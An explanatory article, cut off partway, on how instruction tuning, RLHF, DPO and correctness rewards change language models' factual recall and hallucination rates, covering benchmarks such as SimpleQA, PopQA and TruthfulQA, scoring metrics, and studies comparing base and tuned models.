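# Instruction tuning, RLHF and DPO: their effects on factual recall and hallucination in language models

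## The training stages and how factual accuracy is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers build one in two broad phases. Pretraining produces a base model by training the network on trillions of words, from which it learns most of the facts it can later state. Tuning, also called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions. Developers train it to imitate example answers, train it on judgements of which of two answers is better, or reward it when its answer matches one known to be true.

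A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its own weights, without documents or a search engine. Tuning is much shorter than pretraining, but it still changes how often the model gets those facts right and how often it hallucinates, meaning that it presents a false factual statement as true. Whether a tuning method appears to help or harm factual accuracy depends a good deal on what researchers measure.

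### From base model to assistant

Pretraining uses ordinary documents such as web pages and encyclopedia articles. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, both name George W. Bush. The base model then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009, while Tülu 3 gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

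Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes next in the usual order. Developers collect instructions with example answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The method is still next-token prediction, but only the answer counts towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a question q and an answer of n tokens a₁ … aₙ, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, write the loss as

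L = −(1/n) · Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

One of their training questions is who edited the film *Oppenheimer*, with the answer "Jennifer Lame". Treat each name as one token, and suppose the model gives "Jennifer" a probability of 0.5 and then "Lame" a probability of 0.1. The loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.50. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.11. Each token is scored separately, given the earlier tokens of the example answer. The formula has no term for whether the answer is true or whether the base model could have produced it, so training pushes the model towards "Lame" even if the name is new to it. Because probabilities sum to one, making "Jennifer Lame" more likely takes probability away from other replies, including "I don't know".

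In preference training, a person or another model judges which of two whole answers to the same prompt is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes it, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer human labellers would prefer, and reinforcement learning then tunes the language model to score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Lambert points out that preference training, unlike instruction tuning, also shows a model which kinds of response to avoid. However, preferences are an indirect signal of truth, because a judge who cannot check a date may still prefer the answer that contains one.

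The newest stage uses a correctness reward. The model produces answers, a checker compares each with a known correct answer, and training makes the matching ones more likely. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the common version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as RLHF with a fixed rule-based checker in place of the learned reward model. An answer's style affects the reward only if it changes whether the checker finds a match. Under the simplest such reward, "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong answer.

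Olmo 3, an open family of models, illustrates the relative size of the training stages. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage. To make the reasoning version, the developers then trained the model to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers, applied DPO with about 200,000 pairs, and finished with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. This order is conventional but not required, and six other versions go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Families like this are useful for studying factual accuracy because the developers released the model after each stage, so researchers can compare versions before and after a given stage. Finished models from different companies differ in many ways at once,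 which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one method.

### Where the tuning answers come from

Example answers can come from people, from another model, or from the model being trained. The InstructGPT models of 2022 were trained on human data. Answers written by another model, usually a stronger proprietary one, are called imitation data and are much cheaper to collect. Imitation data can also come from models with public weights, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which generated Olmo 3's 2.3 million worked answers.

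Developers can also sample answers from the model itself and train it on the good ones. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a method of this kind among its comparisons. The model writes several lines of reasoning for each question, then trains on one that reached the right answer. Data sampled from the model being trained is called on-policy, while data from people, other models or a fixed old collection is off-policy. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy, because the model keeps generating fresh answers as it trains. DPO can be either, depending on where its answer pairs come from.

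An answer from outside the model can contain an unfamiliar fact, one that the base model cannot reliably produce, and the instruction-tuning loss trains the model to state it anyway. An answer sampled from the model contains only what it could already say, but it can still be false, so the filtering matters.

### Three ways a factual answer fails

Suppose someone asks a model which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and the model names a band other than Oasis, the correct answer. The model may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but failed to recall it for this question. Either way, it also guessed when it could have abstained by saying "I don't know" or declining to answer. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these failures, though their remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more or better pretraining, while tuning might improve or worsen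 poor recall and reckless guessing. Tuning can also erase a fact that the base model had, with the same effect as if the model had never stored it.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate missing facts from unrecalled ones. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether the model knew the fact in a usable way, they asked four questions without the passage: two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse, such as asking who played at the club instead of where Oasis played. They asked each question eight times, and the model passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

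The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not produce directly. Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as "stored" with one success out of two but as "known" only with four out of four. Wikipedia is also among the best-covered sources, and the models would surely have stored a smaller share of obscure facts from elsewhere. Even so, a wrong answer from a strong model is poor evidence that it has not stored the fact.

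Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six base models and their tuned versions as the models judged whether statements, some of them negated, were true. In every model, the classifiers could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly. Several base models still answered badly, and tuning corrected their answers. Judging a given statement is easier than recalling a name from memory, so this shows only that a model can hold information it fails to use, and that tuning can correct this.

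Measuring guessing requires a separate test to decide when a model should have abstained. For TruthRL, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and classed the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. A model could fail that test on a fact and still pass the sentence-completion test of Calderon and colleagues, so whether it counts as knowing the fact depends on how it is asked.

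### Scoring short answers

Most experiments on recall use closed-book questions, which the model must answer without access to any source. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which compares the model to a student in a closed-book exam. Closed-book accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.

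Accuracy scores also depend on how answers are marked. Roberts and colleagues used exact match, which requires the answer to equal a reference answer after minor changes to case and punctuation. They reviewed 150 answers marked wrong under this rule and found that 20 were right but phrased differently, 20 were right but missing from the reference list, and 17 were to questions with no definite answer. Other researchers accept any output that contains a reference answer, which favours long replies and lists of candidates. Tuning changes how answers are phrased and how long they are, so it can change a score without changing the facts a model can recall.

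Accuracy also doesn't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. TruthRL therefore uses two more rates, both taken over all questions: the abstention rate and the hallucination rate, which is the share answered falsely. Its truthfulness score is a weighted sum of the three rates. With the default weights, a right answer counts +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the score equals accuracy minus the hallucination rate.

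Two hypothetical models receive the same 100 questions. Model A answers all of them, getting 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 35 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 50.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 35% | A |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 50% | – |
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 60% | 15% | B |
| Share wrong among attempted answers | 60% | 30% | B |
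| Truthfulness score | −20 | +20 | B |

Model A has higher accuracy, but model B does much better on every measure that counts false statements. B could be the same model as A with 50 answers withheld, 5 of them right and 45 wrong. Accuracy would then drop by five points without the model losing any facts. If a study reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether the model forgot facts or withheld answers.

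Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses p points, A scores 40 − 60p and B scores 35 − 15p, so B is ahead when p exceeds one ninth. The penalty also determines when guessing raises the expected score. With accuracy as the target, any guess with a chance of being right does so. With the truthfulness score, a guess must be more likely right than wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) discusses p = 9, at which guessing helps only above 90% confidence. No single value of p is right for every use, since a wrong answer can do more harm in a pharmacy than in a pub quiz.

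Real models differ in the same way. On the benchmark in that 2024 paper, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly, and almost never abstained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o's accuracy is nine points higher, but its truthfulness score is fifteen points lower (−22.6 against −7.2).

The paper's summary metric is an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted answers that are right. Model A scores 40% and model B 46.7%. According to the paper, this metric still encourages guessing. An extra guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score, which for model B is about 23%.

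"Hallucination rate" also has more than one definition. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) divides the wrong answers by the attempted questions only, which gives model B 30% instead of 15%. The two rates can differ widely. In the *HalluLens* tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct declined 83% of the questions and got 48% of its attempts wrong, so it answered only 8% of all questions incorrectly. The paper also reserves the word "hallucination" for output that conflicts with the training data or the prompt. By that definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, although the answer is out of date. Most of the experiments on tuning count any false answer as a hallucination.

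### The question sets

Four collections, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, supply most of the closed-book questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 question-and-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts. *Natural Questions* (Redfield, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) consists of real, anonymised Google searches, for which annotators marked the answers in Wikipedia pages. Both are now too easy to separate the strongest models, but they remain useful for the small models on which researchers can afford to compare tuning methods. In the TruthRL experiments, for example, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 43.9% on Natural Questions.

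PopQA tests recall of rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built the benchmark's 14,000 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models from 6 billion parameters up to a version of GPT-3 all scored between 15% and 19%. Those models are old, but the pattern explains why an average over well-known subjects can hide a change in accuracy on rare ones. PopQA's original scoring has no separate category for declining to answer.

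SimpleQA, the benchmark on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed, has 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time and that two people reached independently. The benchmark includes a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong, so a low score does not mean that a model is usually wrong about ordinary matters. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Under the original rules, a reply that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if it hedges. A later revision, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), counts a hedged list of candidates as not attempted if it does not settle on one, so the same reply can count as a hallucination under the original rules and an abstention under the revised ones.

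TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is often used alongside these sets, but it tests whether models repeat falsehoods that are common in human writing. It has 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. In 2021 the largest models were generally the least truthful, which fits the test's aim, since models that imitate web text better also repeat its misconceptions.

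A good score on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of good recall. The questions test common misconceptions, so a model can reject every myth in the set and still not know who edited a film. The benchmark also counts "No comment" as truthful. The best model of 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Tuning that makes a model more cautious can therefore raise its truthfulness score without improving recall.

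The commonly used multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA tests which of several fixed answers is most probable under the model, not what the model would write. Bang and colleagues examined the errors of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct on this version and concluded that its answers to more than 200 items, about a quarter of the set, could have been factually correct. They also found doubtful reference answers, and they regard the benchmark as saturated because its questions have entered training data. Gains on TruthfulQA after tuning are at most weak evidence about misconceptions and caution.

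### Scoring long answers

A biography or an explanation may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore, from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, deals with this by splitting the answer into short statements with one piece of information each and checking every statement against a reference source, in their case Wikipedia. The score of one answer is

supported claims ÷ all claims

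and the score of a model is the average over the prompts that it answers. Abstentions drop out. "Unsupported" is close to "false" but not identical, because a true detail may be missing from the reference.

The measure captures precision, the share of the model's claims that are right, but not how much of the relevant truth the model states. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score higher by abstaining more or by writing fewer facts. For example, suppose a biography has 30 claims. Of the first 10, which cover basics such as nationality and profession, 9 are right. Of the other 20, on prizes and dates, 9 are right. The score is 18 out of 30, or 60%. If the same model stops after the tenth claim, the score rises to 90%, but the reader gets half as many true facts. Claims late in an answer were also markedly less accurate than early ones in all three systems that Min and colleagues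 examined.

Abstention has a similar effect. ChatGPT's score in that study fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A model that wrote one biography at each of those scores would average 48%, but it would score 80% if it declined the obscure one. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and scored 58.3% on the rest, while the older InstructGPT declined 0.5% and scored 42.5%. Counting each abstention as a zero changes the scores to about 50% and 42%, so abstention accounts for only part of ChatGPT's lead.

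One remedy is to also measure how much correct information an answer contains. Bang and colleagues compare the number of supported claims in each answer with a target of 32 and combine the result with precision. Claude 3 Haiku had higher precision than the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, 65% to 57%, but made fewer supported claims, and both models had a combined score of 58.5%. When a tuning experiment reports only a rise in FActScore, it helps to also check the number of claims per answer and the share of prompts the model declined.

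## Whether instruction tuning brings out stored facts or suppresses them

One view is that instruction tuning leaves a base model's stored facts unchanged and only teaches the model how to present them. Another is that tuning also reduces recall somewhat, because the tuned model no longer produces certain facts that the base model could. Experiments that put the same closed-book questions to a base model and its tuned version partly support both views. The results depend largely on whether the base model gets a fair chance to answer in the expected form.

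### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, the best-known version of the format view. They hold that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that tuning teaches it which style of answer to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant. They tested this by tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without any preference training. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote most of the rest themselves.

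Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

This is good evidence that a model needs few examples to learn how an assistant should write. It is much weaker evidence about recall, because the crowd workers chose the answer they preferred and could have picked a fluent one with a wrong date. Zhou and colleagues did not compare closed-book accuracy before and after tuning. Their hypothesis is also mainly about where knowledge comes from, and a model could learn all its facts in pretraining but still lose access to some of them during tuning.

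*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis doesn't precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats", so its supporters and critics often argue about different claims. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of tuning is superficial by adding only the superficial part to a base model and comparing the result with the fully tuned model. That part accounted for much of the improvement, especially in safety, but not all of it. A simpler test for factual recall is to compare how many questions a tuned model and its base model get right when both answer in the right format. If tuning changes only the format, the two scores should be the same.

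### Why a base model can look worse than it is

Yuan, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran an early version of this test in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall*. They built FACT-BENCH, a set of 20,000 short questions based on Wikidata, and evaluated 31 models on a hand-checked subset of 2,000. The models are long out of date, but the results clearly show how format can distort a comparison.

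Three of the models are LLaMA-7B, a base model, and two tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B is a chatbot, and Yuan and colleagues tuned the other version on 5,000 FACT-BENCH questions and answers. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Exact match, no examples | Answer appears in output, no examples | Exact match, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 14.65 | 35.20 | 35.05 |
| Vicuna-7B | 24.65 | 33.25 | 31.00 |
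| LLaMA-7B tuned on FACT-BENCH | 28.75 | 29.85 | – |

When the prompt contains no examples and answers are scored by exact match, tuning seems to double the model's accuracy. But the base model scores higher when the correct answer only has to appear somewhere in the output. For example, one question asks in which city and state Dan Wickline was born. A base model might reply with a full sentence about Wickline and then keep writing. Even if that sentence contains "Norwalk, California", the reply scores zero on exact match because it includes other text. A model tuned on short answers writes only the place, so its reply can match the reference answer.

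The difference between the first two columns shows how many right answers each model lost because of formatting. LLaMA-7B lost more than 20 points, Vicuna about 9, and the model tuned on FACT-BENCH only 1. Tuning on short answers therefore almost eliminated the formatting problem, but the tuned model produced the right answer to about five fewer questions per hundred than the base model.

The looser measure favours long replies, so the last column gives a fairer comparison. Ten worked examples in the prompt show a base model what kind of answer to give, without changing its weights. With these examples, LLaMA-7B scored 35.05% on exact match, four points ahead of Vicuna, and led by about two points on the looser measure.

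The gap varied widely between model families. With ten examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B scored 40.75% on exact match and its tuned version 27.20%, while Falcon-40B scored 42.25% and its tuned version 40.00%. Without examples, Falcon-40B's tuned version led even on the looser measure, 40.25% to 30.90%, although Yuan and colleagues summarise their results as a win for base models on that measure. Tuning brought out facts that the base model failed to give in reply to a bare question. A few examples in the prompt did the same for the base model and put it back ahead.

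In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba found a similar loss in Llama 2. Their benchmark, BELIEF, covers 41 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's employer, and tests each fact with many wordings. In the fairest comparison, the prompt included four examples in the same wording as the question, and an answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in the output.

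| Llama 2 size | Base | Tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 67.0% | 60.1% | −6.9 |
| 13 billion | 70.8% | 64.8% | −6.0 |
| 70 billion | 77.8% | 72.3% | −5.5 |

Answer format is unlikely to explain these differences, because both versions of the smallest model gave a one-word answer about 93% of the time and the scoring did not penalise extra words.

Zhao and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling 100 answers to a prompt and counting how many matched the model's main answer. This share was about 9 points lower than accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter base model and about 20 points higher for the tuned version. Combined with the accuracy figures, this implies that roughly 80% of the tuned model's samples agreed with its main answer, against 58% for the base model, even though the tuned model was less accurate.

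### A larger loss in Gemma 3

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report the largest recent difference. They entered a competition in which models with up to 32 billion parameters had to supply facts from memory, without search or further training. The questions covered six relations, including the area of a place, the seating capacity of a venue and the city where a person died. Some questions had no answer, for example because the person was still alive. A system got full marks for leaving those blank and nothing for guessing.

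Khalil and Mourad's entry used the base version of Google's Gemma-3-27B and scored 0.684 out of 1. Their best system with the tuned version scored 0.568, but the two systems also differed in how they prompted the model and chose answers. To get the area of Vygozero, a Russian lake, for example, they gave the base model complete sentences stating the areas of Lake Victoria and other places, then the unfinished sentence "The total area of Vygozero is". The system sampled 64 or more continuations and kept the answers that recurred. The tuned model received questions through its chat interface, with examples and detailed instructions, and then checked each candidate answer. To isolate the effect of the weights, Khalil and Mourad also ran the sentence-completion system on both versions. The gap shrank from 0.116 to 0.085, so most of it did not come from the chat interface.

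They repeated the comparison with three other pairs of models. They also ran a smaller test on 100 questions about areas, counting an answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. They asked each question in several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers, and reported the best wording for each model. The table shows how often the most common answer was right, how often any sampled answer was right, and how much worse the tuned weights did in the full competition task.

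| Model | Most common answer right: base | Most common answer right: tuned, same prompt | Any sample right: base → tuned | Loss in full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.016 |

Khalil and Mourad report the fall from 0.95 to 0.69 for the completion prompt in their text, but for the chat interface in their table. The discrepancy probably matters little, since the tuned Gemma-3-27B got 58% of the questions right with the completion prompt and 59% through chat.

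The loss was greatest for exact figures. In the comparison between the two complete systems, the base model led by 0.820 to 0.617 on areas and by 0.316 to 0.160 on seating capacities, but only by 0.958 to 0.946 on which countries share a border. Every area and capacity question has an answer, so a difference in willingness to leave answers blank cannot explain the gap. Borders are common knowledge that both versions recall well, whereas the area of a Russian lake may have appeared only a few times in the training data.

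The loss in performance seems to vary between tuned models. Gemma-2-27B is about as large as Gemma-3-27B, but its tuned weights caused no loss in the full task. The cause is more likely to be something in how Google tuned the newer models than instruction tuning in general, but four pairs are too few to identify it.

### Whether the missing facts are gone

When the correct area stopped appearing in the samples, Khalil and Mourad concluded that the tuned Gemma model "forgot facts it learned". Later in the paper they describe such facts as extremely rare in the model's output, and their data support only this more cautious description.

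Eight to 12 samples can easily miss an answer that the model still gives occasionally. Suppose the base model gives the right area in half of its samples and the tuned model in one out of twenty. The chance that twelve samples contain no right answer is 0.5¹², or about 1 in 4,000, for the base model and 0.95¹², or 54%, for the tuned model. The tuned model would therefore seem to have lost the fact on more than half of such questions, even though it can still produce it. A miss is even more likely if the tuned Gemma models repeat themselves as the tuned Llama 2 models did, because twelve samples would then contain fewer different answers.

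A different wording might also have produced the answer. Zhao and colleagues measured how much wording matters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. Without examples in the prompt, it answered 34% of the questions correctly on average. With the best single wording for each kind of fact, it answered 66%. Counting a fact as known if any wording produced it raised the figure to 82%. Some of those successes must be lucky guesses, especially where there are few possible answers, such as the continent a country belongs to. Even so, failure on one prompt is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored a fact. Showing that tuning had erased the areas would take far more samples, many wordings, and a test like the one Calderon and colleagues used, in which the model continues the original passage.

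Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for changes inside the network instead. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had only instruction tuning and with the finished chat model, and did the same for a Mistral model. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. The model judges a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its internal states.
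2. It judges a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. It judges the false statement again, but the researchers replace one internal state with the matching state from the true statement.

If the replacement shifts the verdict from "false" towards "true", that part of the network carries relevant knowledge. Repeating the third step for every layer and word maps where the model uses the fact.

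Tuning hardly changed the maps. On seven sets of statements, the base Llama model's map and that of either tuned version had a correlation of about 0.98 or higher. Du and colleagues also moved internal states from one model to another. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned models, but states from the tuned models often failed in the base model. Tuning apparently added new ways of representing facts without disabling the old ones.

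This makes it unlikely that factual memory is rewritten wholesale, but it doesn't rule out the loss of individual facts. The models only had to classify simple statements as true or false. A map also shows where a model handles a type of fact, so two models could have the same map even if one had lost a particular fact, such as the area of a lake.

It is also hard to attribute the lost recall to instruction tuning specifically, because Khalil and Mourad compared only the base models with the finished chat models. Google used reinforcement learning as well as supervised training to make the Gemma 3 chat models, and Meta did the same for Llama 2, so any of these stages could have caused the drop. The version of LLaMA-7B that Yuan and colleagues tuned themselves is better evidence, since it had only supervised training and still lost about five points. But its training answers included facts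 that the base model did not know, which can itself cause errors. Reinforcement learning that rewards correctness can also recover some suppressed answers, so low recall after tuning is not always permanent.

### Stored facts that tuning cannot bring out

A tuned model may also fail on a fact because the base model stored it in a form that the tuned model cannot use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this by training small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, so they knew exactly which facts each model had seen and in what form. Every biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. After pretraining, they tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

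In the simplest version, each person had one biography, and the six facts always came in the same order. The model learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly and to answer the questions used in tuning, but it averaged only 9.7% on questions about people left out of tuning. It did best, at 33%, on birth dates, which came directly after the person's name in the text. A larger model and more than a thousand passes through the biographies did not solve the problem.

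Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, even though the facts and the tuning stayed the same.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the difference to how the model stored the facts. They trained simple classifiers to predict a person's employer from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier was right only about 2% of the time until the text reached the words just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the earlier sentences together, not from the person's name. A question gives the name without those sentences, so it lacks the cue the model needs. With five varied biographies per person, the classifier was almost always right as soon as the name had appeared.

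The format view therefore holds only for facts that the model has linked to the right subject. Tuning can teach a model to answer questions about those facts, but it does not create missing links. Famous people and places appear on the web in many wordings, which should help models form the links. An obscure fact may appear only once, which may be one reason models recall facts about unpopular subjects so poorly. With the invented biographies, however, giving varied biographies to only some of the people also improved the answers about the rest.

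Allen-Zhu and Li also raised accuracy by mixing questions about half of the people into pretraining, alongside one biography of each person. The model then answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly. Training on the questions and biographies together seemed to make the model store the facts in a more usable way.

### Teaching questions before facts

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the order of training matters in the same way for a large model that has already been pretrained. They used Llama 2 and Wikipedia articles about films and other subjects from 2023, most of which were new to the model. Another language model generated roughly five questions for each article. The researchers set aside 256 film articles for the test and used another 1,720, with their questions, as practice material. They trained Llama 2 on the test articles but not on the test questions.

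In the standard order, the model trained first on all the articles and then on the practice questions. In the reverse order, which Jiang and colleagues call pre-instruction-tuning, it trained first on the practice questions together with their articles, and then on the test articles. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the test questions.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
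| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles, almost no questions | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Articles and practice questions all mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Practice questions alone, then with their articles, then test articles | 48.1% | – |

Instruction tuning in the standard order brought out some extra facts, adding about three points for the smaller model and five for the larger. This is more than the results on invented biographies would lead us to expect, and Jiang and colleagues attribute it to Llama 2's varied pretraining, which had already given it some practice at answering questions. Putting the questions first added roughly another 15 points. Even then, the models failed to recall many of the facts, scoring well below the 72.2% and 78.2% that the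 untuned models reached with the relevant article in the prompt.

By the end of training in the standard order, the model could predict the text of the test articles almost perfectly, so a failure to learn the text doesn't explain the gap. Jiang and colleagues attribute it to the difference between articles and questions. In the article on *Oppenheimer*, the sentence that credits Jennifer Lame with the editing doesn't name the film. A model can learn to continue that sentence without linking Lame to *Oppenheimer*. It is more likely to form that link when trained on an article about a new film if it has already been trained on questions about who edited other films.

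Several further experiments support this explanation:

- **Forgetting:** The questions might have erased facts from the test articles. To check, the researchers mixed those articles into the question stage. Accuracy was 30.2%, almost the same as before, so forgetting was not the problem.
- **Order within practice:** When the model saw each practice question three times and then its article three times, it later scored 38.2% on the test questions. With the articles first, it scored 27.2%.
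- **Questions without articles:** Practising on questions alone before reading the test articles gave the smaller model only 28.6%. It also had to see how answers appear in articles.
- **Other subjects:** When the practice material was not about films, pre-instruction-tuning still beat the standard order, by 36.9% to 23.6% for the smaller model.

In the Llama 2 experiment, the model learns facts and ways of asking for them from the same training material, so it is hard to separate the two. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated them by training small models on the capitals of invented countries. One model was first trained on 1,000 capitals in five forms, including statements, questions and commands, and a second on the same capitals only as statements. Both then had identical training on 1,000 new capitals, always in the form "The capital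 of X is Y".

Both models correctly completed that sentence for more than 99% of the new capitals tested. With the prompt "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the statement-only model scored 0% and the other 97.7%. Training the statement-only model four times as long on the new capitals did not help. A researcher who tried only the second prompt would have seen no sign that the statement-only model had stored any of the facts.

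The first-stage facts did not need to be true. When Jang and colleagues gave every country in that stage another country's capital, the model still scored 63.9% on the new capitals with the unfamiliar prompt. This strongly supports the idea that models can learn a format separately from facts. But accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5% with a prompt that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with any first-stage form, such as "X's capital is".

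The researchers also found that much of the effect depended on the model's internal state just before it gave the answer. When they replaced the state produced by the failing prompt in the statement-only model with the one produced by the familiar sentence, accuracy on the failing prompt rose from 0% to 96.3%, so the facts were already in the weights. Nobody has tried this replacement in Gemma 3, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism accounts for the missing areas there.

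For developers, these results favour showing a model some questions and answers before it has finished learning its facts. They do not show that tuning improves recall of facts from ordinary pretraining, because the gains in these experiments were for facts the model learned after tuning. Adding facts late also has drawbacks. Jiang and colleagues found that the more thoroughly Llama 2 learned the new articles, the more of its earlier knowledge it lost, as measured on Natural Questions. After several passes through plain articles, it also had trouble answering in the expected format, so they had to include 64 question-and-answer pairs even in the articles-only condition.

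*InstructReplay* (2026) used questions and answers to train new facts into models that had already been instruction-tuned. This mainly harmed the models' ability to write useful replies, and they stopped answering at length. To limit this damage, the paper has the original model answer a set of general instructions before the new training begins, then mixes those answers in with the new facts. This reduced the average decline in general performance from 28.1 points to 2.4, while accuracy on the new facts stayed within two points of ordinary fine-tuning.

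## Why tuning on unfamiliar facts increases hallucination

The people who write example answers for instruction tuning rarely know which facts the base model has stored, so some of their answers contain facts the model doesn't know. Researchers suspected early on that training on such answers teaches a model to make things up. Experiments since 2024 confirm that this training can do harm, and they point to two separate effects. The model may learn to guess when it doesn't know the answer, and it may start to make mistakes about facts it used to recall.

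### The argument that imitation teaches guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, he compared a model's stored facts to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and tuning to learning a procedure that reads answers off the graph. If the tuning data pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "Sci-Fi", and the base model already has that fact, it learns to look up what it knows and say it. If the data pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*, and the base model has never come across that answer, it has nothing to look up. Training on this example teaches the model to guess a plausible title, even though the example's answer is correct.

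*Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) restates the argument and describes two possible outcomes. The model may memorise the question and its answer, which does little harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it may generalise from the pair and learn to make up answers. Developers want tuning to generalise, so they cannot count on the first outcome. Goldberg concludes that training for factual questions needs reinforcement learning, in which a made-up answer usually earns a low score.

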